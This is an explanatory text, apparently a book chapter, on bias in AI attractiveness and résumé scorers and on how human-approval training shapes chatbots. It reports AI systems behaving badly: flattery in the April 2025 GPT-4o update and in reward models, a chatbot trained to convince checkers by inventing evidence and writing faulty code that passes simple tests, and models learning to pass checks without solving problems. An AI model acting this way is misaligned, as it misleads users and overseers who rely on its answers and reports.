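On average, the human raters scored Black faces 0.10 lower than white ones, and the model scored them 0.09 lower. These averages suggest that the model roughly reproduced human bias, though Hamel and Busch conclude that such models amplify it. The model's training data included no Black faces, so the gap can't come from ratings of Black people in that data. It may reflect other differences between the photos, or features that the SCUT raters rated highly in Asian and white faces.

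Next they ran both models on FairFace, a set of more than 80,000 photos balanced by ethnicity. Black faces averaged 0.019 below white ones under the SCUT model and 0.031 below under the MEBeauty model. MEBeauty, the more diverse training set, made this gap slightly larger. Biased labels would have this effect, because the MEBeauty model learned from ratings in which Black faces scored lowest.

These gaps are small, however. Hamel and Busch found statistically significant differences between nearly every pair of groups, but with so many photos even a trivial difference is significant. The SCUT model scored Middle Eastern faces highest on average and the MEBeauty model scored East Asian faces highest, so neither ranked White faces first.

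Better accuracy would not remove this kind of bias. Earlier scorers had reproduced people's biases along with their ratings. In *Ethically aligned Deep Learning*, Danner, Weber and colleagues (2021) built a scorer whose results correlated at 0.96 with human ratings, and they therefore also proposed a separate method for removing the bias.

Beauty scorers can disagree with each other and still rank the same groups last. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) applied three scorers to 51,300 faces from 27 image generators. Most of the image prompts named an ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation, and none mentioned looks. The scorers agreed only moderately with each other (correlations of 0.41 to 0.51) and with human raters (0.48 to 0.61). One ranked white faces first and another Korean faces, but all of them put Ethiopian, Black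 and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places.

The scorers caused only part of this difference. On photographs of real people, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23, 0.38 and 0.03 standard deviations under the three scorers. On generated faces it was 0.61, 0.74 and 0.17, so the generators apparently improved white people's looks more than Black people's. An audit using only generated faces would have attributed the whole difference to the scorers, a mistake Xu also warns against.

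Practical Dermatology's *AI Beauty Tools May Favor Narrower Facial Aesthetic Standards* (2026) reports a review suggesting that independent AI models may be converging on a narrow and often westernised standard of facial beauty. Alvero and colleagues' results support this better for the bottom of the ranking than for the top. When patients bring AI-edited pictures of themselves to a plastic surgeon, the review advises the surgeon to consider screening them for body dysmorphic disorder, an obsessive concern with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

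### When a chatbot judges by looks

A chatbot that accepts images can rate a face without special training. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on a standard research set of faces and found that the models systematically overrated attractiveness. The researchers work for Qoves, which offers its own facial assessments and so has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots rate faces badly.

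A model that uses attractiveness to answer questions about something else has a more serious problem. People tend to assume that someone good-looking is also trustworthy, intelligent or successful, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters.

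Researchers used photos of 462 people, each in an original version and one with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Human raters had found 96% of the people more attractive with the filter and nobody less attractive. The researchers showed a model one photo at a time and asked it 91 questions about the person's job, character and circumstances. Each question had two possible answers, such as confident or insecure. To keep the wording from deciding the result, they put each question in four different orders and ran everything three times, about 7 million prompts in total.

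On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers to 83.8% of the questions, according to the results table (the abstract gives 86.2%). For questions with a good and a bad answer, the figure was 92.6%, and in almost all of those cases the filtered photo got the good answer more often. The effect was stronger for pictures of women. The filter also strengthened gender bias in five of the seven models but weakened racial bias in three.

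These percentages show how often the researchers could detect an effect, not how large it was, and with hundreds of matched photos they could detect a fairly small one. The models also had no way to decline to answer, which is the only sensible response to being asked to judge a stranger's trustworthiness from a photo. A beauty filter smooths the skin, so it may change how old or healthy a person looks as well as how attractive. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how current chatbots behave. But the experiment would be easy to repeat on current chatbots, and a company that shows applicants' photos or video interviews to a model has a good reason to run it.

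### Hiring people who resemble past employees

A hiring program may judge applicants by how closely they resemble people the company has hired before, even though it usually has no photos of them. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had begun building such a program in 2014. It rated applicants from one to five stars and had learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men.

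By 2015 Amazon's developers had realised that the program was not rating applicants for technical jobs fairly. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and the graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the program to ignore those terms but could not be sure that it wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. The program also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon eventually disbanded the team, and told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates.

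More women's résumés would not necessarily have prevented this failure, although most accounts attribute it to the shortage of women in the data and may be right. Suppose a company had 800 male and 200 female applicants, all equally good, and its recruiters hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. A program trained to predict who gets hired will rate men as twice as likely to be hired as women. If 800 women had applied and the recruiters had still hired 10% of them, the program would have learned the same bias from balanced data. The developers would have needed a different label, such as how well people did the job, though the company would have that only for the people it hired.

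Language models have made it possible to screen résumés without any hiring records. In some systems a model converts the job description and each résumé into embeddings, the lists of numbers described in the previous section, and ranks applicants by how close their résumé's embedding is to the job description's. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models of this kind in 2024 by changing only the names on real résumés. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11%.

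Later experiments with chatbots produced different results. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Models that had seemed unbiased then favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

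The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model and the prompt, so an employer can't assume that test results from one setup apply to another. Some of the chatbots' preferences may come from their developers' attempts to correct the older kind of bias.

Chatbots can also favour writing that resembles their own. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found in 2025 that models preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, even when the content was equally good. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. An applicant who guesses which model the employer uses can therefore gain an advantage by using it too, without being any better at the job.

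### Whether people judge any better

Employers can reply, with strong evidence, that human recruiters are biased too. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and reported in 2022 that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points. An and colleagues estimated differences of about the same size for chatbots, although they applied an assumed cut-off to scores instead of counting replies from real employers.

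People are also swayed by looks. Gulati and colleagues took the photos they showed to their models from an earlier study of human judgement, published by the Royal Society (2024). Participants in that study rated faces without knowing that some had a beauty filter, and attractiveness again affected judgements of women more than of men.

Alvero and colleagues found that how people judge a job applicant can depend on the other faces they have just seen. The researchers asked 570 Americans to assess candidates for a customer service job. Everyone rated the same 12 test candidates, with photos of real people, mixed in with eight other profiles. Depending on the participant, those eight had ordinary photos, retouched photos, or AI-generated faces that the researchers had picked for their exceptional looks. Participants who saw the AI-generated faces wanted to interview 72.5% of the test candidates,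 compared with 77.4% for those who saw ordinary photos, and rated the candidates as less trustworthy. Retouched photos had no such effect. The difference in interviews was only just statistically significant, and ordinary AI-generated faces might have a smaller effect.

So a biased program may be no worse than the recruiter it replaces, and it is much easier to test, because testers can run the same résumé through it a thousand times under different names, which they can't do with a recruiter. But human bias varies between employers. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, so an applicant treated unfairly by one company might have done better at another. If most companies use the same few models, an applicant whose résumé is underrated by one model could lose out almost everywhere.

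Leaving the final decision to a person may not help much. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 528 people chose applicants to interview, some of them with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, perhaps because they knew they were in a study. When the AI was severely biased towards one group, they followed its recommendations up to about 90% of the time.

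## Human approval as the measure of a good chatbot answer

The chatbots that now judge faces and résumés learned much of their behaviour from human judgements. A model trained only on web text continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on answers that people preferred. There is no correct answer to a request for a wedding toast or for advice about a quarrel with a sister, so human approval is the obvious substitute.

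### Turning comparisons into a score

A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the scores with the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If three raters in four prefer A, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1.

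Next, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually adds the penalty described earlier for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

Under this formula, a slight bias among raters can become a strong bias in the chatbot. Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, which gives it a score advantage of about 0.2, and that the chatbot originally wrote both versions equally often. With β at 1, the trained chatbot will give the more flattering answer 55% of the time. Lowering β increases the selection pressure, so the same rater bias produces the flattering answer 88% of the time at 0.1 and 98% at 0.05.

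### What raters can judge in a few minutes

Raters can easily tell whether an answer is polite, readable and on topic. They have more trouble telling whether a program handles unusual inputs, whether a cited court case exists, or whether an answer has left out a crucial fact.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training a chatbot on judgements like these. They gave people three to ten minutes to check its answers to questions about a long text, or short programs it had written. The training made the chatbot better at convincing the checkers but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained chatbot sometimes invented supporting evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the checkers' simple tests.

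More time would help with some of these errors, but not with advice whose value depends on what happens next. A user who asks whether to leave a job can immediately rate the answer for tone and plausibility, but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

### What else earns approval

Length has the best-documented effect. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots with a reward based only on answer length and got most of the improvement that ordinary preference training had produced. Either the reward models had mostly learned to favour length, or the tests used to measure improvement also favoured long answers, and probably both are true.

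Formatting matters less once length is taken into account. In August 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on pairs of answers, added style features to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimated the effect of each. The last column below converts their coefficients into the chance of winning an otherwise even contest for an answer that has one standard deviation more of the feature:

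| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Bulleted or numbered lists | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% |

When the operators left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long. These figures don't prove that voters like length for its own sake, since a longer answer may contain more of what they asked for.

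Confident wording makes errors harder to spot. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that raters found fewer factual mistakes in assertive answers than in cautious ones, even after allowing for how many mistakes the answers contained. Training a chatbot on such ratings does little to teach it to express doubt.

A flattering answer can score higher than a truthful one. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on messages in which users stated common misconceptions. It scored a flattering answer that agreed with the user above a brief truthful correction 95% of the time. A fuller, more helpful correction did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher about 45% of the time. The improvement suggests that chatbots can earn approval for a correction if they explain it well.

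### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

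OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

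The thumbs data is therefore the most likely cause, though this is not proven. OpenAI called its assessment early and said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. But the explanation is plausible, because a paid rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up may be judging an answer about their own marriage or business plan. A thumbs-down is also more informative than a thumbs-up, since it usually means something went wrong, while a thumbs-up may only mean the answer was pleasant.

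OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. A small group of users also tried the new model in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and they seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures are similar to the signal OpenAI had just added to training, so the test was unlikely to reveal a fault in that signal. Tinder's plan to judge its photo selector by match rates has the same weakness.

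The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said after talking to the model that it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable metrics instead of these impressions, and has since called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

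### What flattery does to users

User approval doesn't reliably expose sycophancy, because people tend to prefer flattering answers. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

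Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in political conversations the same year, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short chats with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased.

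Both studies measured attitudes and intentions soon after brief conversations, so neither shows that flattery does lasting damage. The evidence that ratings mislead is stronger, since in both studies people preferred the answers that left them more sure of themselves.

### Leaderboards that count votes

Developers also use approval to compare finished chatbots. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, is the best-known example. A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, written on the scale that chess players use:

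P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score_A − score_B)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of their decided contests, and one with an 11-point lead wins 51.6%. The formula accounts for each opponent's strength, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of other contests connects them.

This is a better-designed popularity contest than a download chart. Voters do not see the models' names or how others have voted, so an early lead does not attract more votes as it did in Music Lab. But the voters have the same limits as paid raters, and nobody checks how carefully they read.

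Meta showed how much a developer can gain by aiming at these voters. In April 2025 it entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which took second place. The operators then said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). When they tested the version Meta had released, it came 32nd.

### The dispute over private testing

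Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. The researchers found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4.

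Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones, which is the regressional failure described earlier. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

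Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That error is the point of the experiment, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from it. The main dispute is over the size of this benefit. The audit's simulation put the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

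A rough calculation supports the lower figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a random error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good versions would, on average, score about 14 points above its true score, or 2.25 times that error. Gains of 50 or 100 points require versions that voters like to different degrees.

In that case most of the winner's lead is real, and Arena argues that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a fair answer if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality. Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that they are, because Meta released a different version from the one tuned for voters.

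The audit also looked at who receives Arena's data. A company whose model takes part can see the prompts that users send to that model, and may train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. They then trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts. Raising the share from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result may not apply to the leaderboard. Still, the fact that the model improved so little on other tasks suggests that it had learned to give answers that score well on this kind of test.

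Part of the dispute was about definitions. Arena complained that the audit put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The published audit lists fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models whose weights anyone can download (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

### How Arena has changed

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets any company test several versions privately. If the company releases one, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is a sensible way to correct for luck, because the new votes are independent of the errors that helped the version win, but it doesn't correct for tuning to voters' tastes, which new voters largely share. The policy also commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that Arena had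 withdrawn without notice.

Arena has also corrected for some of its voters' biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from contests that interrupt an ordinary chat in May 2026. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to remove its effect on the scores.

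Some of Arena's newer rankings depend less on approval. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard has ranked agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) by signals such as whether users download the resulting files. In July, its *Product Changelog* announced rankings that also factor in factual accuracy.

These measures need as much care as votes do. Arena's "steerability" score originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and a model that made none got no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026.

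Also in July, Arena began ranking some models with reward models trained on millions of past votes. This is faster and cheaper than collecting new votes, but a predicted vote can only reflect what earlier voters liked.

### Reward models and African American Language

A reward model can also pick up raters' attitudes toward how people write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, the variety of English that text filters also tend to mark down. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into the dialect. They then checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher.

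All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and by as much as 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but it favoured an answer that supplied a number when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also scored the translated answers lower in general, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. All 17 gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English however the user wrote.

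The translations may account for part of this. Speakers of the dialect had rated an earlier sample from the same translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer in the study contains the spelling "uploat". A reward model that gives lower scores for odd spelling would produce some of the same results.

Mire and colleagues also tested reward models on 2,365 texts that people had written in African American Language, mostly tweets, paired with mainstream versions by human translators. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts are a poor match for what reward models normally score because they were not answers to prompts. The loss of accuracy is well supported for the machine translations, but it is much less certain that reward models generally score the dialect lower.

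It isn't obvious what a chatbot should do instead. In one study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American Language had less trust in a chatbot that used the dialect than in one that used standard English. It seems safer for a chatbot to aim to understand the dialect as well as it understands standard English than to imitate it.

### Why chatbots give typical answers

Raters also seem to like text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this bias in a public dataset of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They picked 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a language model without preference training gave to its words. The more typical answer tended to get the higher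 helpfulness rating, whichever of two such models they used.

They write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(original probability of the answer)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the training formula shows that, among answers of equal quality, preference training raises each original probability to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a model can produce three equally good jokes about coffee, and before training it tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 3, it will tell them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time after training. The first joke's share grows because it was already the most common.

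This explains how a chatbot could become repetitive even if its reward model predicted human ratings perfectly. But some of what the researchers call bias may be good judgement. The paired answers matched on correctness, but the more typical one may also have been clearer, and clarity is part of helpfulness.

Some models repeat themselves even when the task is to vary their answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose among options that should have been equally likely gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases the odds in its favour exceeded a million to one. The models could describe the correct probabilities when asked, and the study traces their repetition to the training that teaches them to follow instructions.

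Zhang and colleagues restored some of the variety lost in preference training by asking models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the variety that the model had before preference training. When asked to name an American state, models usually said California or Texas, but when asked for probabilities, they gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Much of a model's variety therefore survives preference training, even though its usual answers don't show it.

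### Whether all chatbots give the same answer

If every company trains on similar ratings, different chatbots might converge. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. It measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. The researchers described two main clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers.

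Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a proper baseline. The original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. But two people describing a phone case will use many of the same words. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to the same requests are.

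In their re-examination of the metaphors, 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models compared time to a river, and 13.6% mentioned a weaver. In the original researchers' data, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%, so one idea dominated rather than two. That makes the sameness look worse, but many rarer comparisons also appeared, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it exaggerates the problem.

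Neither study shows that human approval causes the similarity between models. Shared training data could also explain it, because companies train their models on much the same web pages and sometimes on the outputs of each other's models.

People who write with a chatbot's help may also start to write more alike. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as a favourite food or festival, with and without AI suggestions that completed their sentences. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. When they started writing about food or a holiday, the AI often suggested pizza or Christmas. Indian participants kept 25% of the suggestions, compared with 19% for the Americans, but had to edit them more often and so saved less time. The experiment doesn't show whether the Western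 slant came from the web text the model was trained on or from the people who rated its answers.

### AI judges in place of people

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, slightly more than the 81% agreement between the experts. This is good evidence for using AI judges on ordinary comparisons, but they have known biases, including a preference for long answers and for their own writing.

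Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers. Scores from AI judges and reward models followed the average human judgement much less closely when the answers divided the raters or were similar in quality. The result for answers of similar quality is partly statistical, because any score correlates less well with ratings that barely differ. Even so, developers who train on these scores push the chatbot towards one answer where people would have accepted several.

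Votes on real websites provide another check on AI judges. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked each answer by its votes against other answers to the same question, because some questions attract far more readers than others. They then asked four AI models to rank answers by likely engagement:

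| Judge | Average correlation with votes | Picked the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 25% |
| Claude | 0.18 | 16% |
| Llama | 0.00 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | −0.08 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | −0.13 | 14% |

All four picked the most popular answer less often than random guessing would have. When asked to write answers that would attract more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, popular answers were distinguished by emotion and memorable phrasing, and answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes.

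This shows that AI judges predict votes poorly, but they may still judge quality well, because votes also depend on who posts first, and a funny story can beat a sound explanation. Zhang and colleagues also had 100 people compare AI answers with matched real ones. The annotators thought the AI answer looked more human in only 7% of the pairs, but preferred it in 60%. So people who compare two answers side by side may approve of different things from people who scroll past and vote. A developer who wants to measure what people like has to choose between these two kinds of approval.

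### Correcting the score

The simplest correction removes the effect of a known bias. A developer can add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the difference in scores becomes

r_A − r_B + c × (difference in length)

After fitting c to the votes, the developer drops the length term and ranks answers by r alone. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues applied a similar correction to AlpacaEval, a test with an AI judge. Without the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be brief or wordy. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and brought the test's ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's. Such corrections work only for biases that somebody has thought to measure. They can also go too far, because some questions need long answers.

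Written rubrics replace a general impression with specific questions, such as whether a medical answer tells the user to seek emergency care. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A flattering answer earns points under such a rubric only if it meets the criteria. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and the medical experiment with rubrics described earlier showed that a chatbot can keep gaining points after its answers stop improving.

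Some tasks can be graded without human approval. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, and sounding confident does not help a wrong answer pass. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training with such automatic checks, and no human ratings, had raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. However, checks can be incomplete, and a model may learn to pass them without solving the problem.

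Most everyday requests also have no answer that a program could check. Jiang and colleagues sorted short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and found that 26,070 allowed many good answers and 8,817 had only one. For the first group, about three quarters of the total, developers still need somebody's opinion of what a good answer is.

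## Why quality is hard to specify

Even with unlimited ratings from careful people, a developer would still have to decide what those ratings should measure. That decision is hard for four reasons. Quality depends on what an item is for. It has several parts, and more of one can mean less of another. People disagree about it even when nobody has made a mistake. And people can recognise some aspects of quality when they see them but can't describe them beforehand.

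Suppose a recipe app trains a model to predict a recipe's average user rating, converts the prediction to a scale from 0 to 100, and displays it as a "quality score".

### Quality for a purpose

A stew that takes six hours may be perfect for a party and useless on a weeknight with hungry children. If half the raters cooked it for one purpose and half for the other, their average score describes neither experience. A score of 70 could mean that a recipe is decent for everything, or that it is excellent for parties and poor for weeknights.

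David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that a critic has to judge each work by how well it fits its purpose, which for a speech is to persuade and for a history to instruct. Even physical measurements have to suit their purpose. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of a designer who sets the height of a kitchen counter by a person's standing height. The measurement may be accurate, but if the person uses a wheelchair, the counter will be out of reach.

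Some features are good for almost any purpose, though, such as correct quantities and complete steps in a recipe. A general score is therefore easier to defend for removing bad recipes than for picking the best one, because the best recipes differ mainly in the purposes they suit.

### Testing what a score measures

Construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure, gives developers a way to look for these mismatches. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, drawing on psychology, education and political science. Applied to the recipe score, they would look something like this:

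| Aspect | What to ask | A check on the recipe score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Biscuits that bake for six hours should not get 95 |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant, and only that? | Ratings may reflect taste but leave out cost and nutrition |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be sound? | Compare it with blind tastings |
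| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | See whether it mostly tracks how professional the photo looks |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the developer didn't use to build it? | See whether people cook the dish again |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support sensible theories about the concept? | Recipes should score higher after a test kitchen has corrected them |
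| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | See whether writers stop posting cheap or unfamiliar dishes |

A score should also be reliable, meaning that the same input gets roughly the same result at different times. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though the teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

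Predictive validity is easy to confuse with accuracy on held-out data, which shows only that the model has learned to predict its labels. Convergent validity can also mislead, because measures may agree only because they share a flaw. Models that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will tend to agree, and so might two recipe sites that both rely on user ratings.

A check of this kind exposed a flaw in a model that American hospitals used to find the patients who most needed extra care. Its developers had used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Only 18% of the patients it picked were Black. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them than on white patients with similar needs. Comparing the model's scores with patients' actual health revealed the problem, which a test of how well it predicted costs would have missed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025)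 applies the same framework to language models that judge answers.

But a developer can't use these checks to decide which idea of quality to adopt. Jacobs and Wallach call quality "an essentially contested construct", meaning that people have several, sometimes conflicting, understandings of it. They ask developers to state which understanding they are measuring. The recipe app's developer could do this by relabelling its number "predicted user rating", which is much easier to check.

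### Parts that compete

Listing the parts of quality doesn't settle how much each should count. Suppose the app rates taste and ease separately, from 0 to 10:

| Recipe | Taste | Ease | Score if taste counts for 70% | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stew | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Pasta | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Casserole | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The casserole is the worst choice under any weights, because the stew tastes better and is just as easy. Choosing between the stew and the pasta means deciding how much taste to give up for an easier evening. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) recommends that benchmarks report every objective separately and disclose any formula that combines them, so that other people can propose different weights. With many objectives, however, few options are worse than another on every count, so somebody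 still has to choose among those that remain.

A weighted sum may also be the wrong kind of formula, because an inedible dish doesn't become good by being quick to make. Some philosophers go further and hold that certain values can't be traded off on a common scale, a view that Sorensen and colleagues admit is incompatible with most machine learning. People choose between taste and convenience every evening, so they can evidently compare the two, but they may not use fixed weights that a model could learn.

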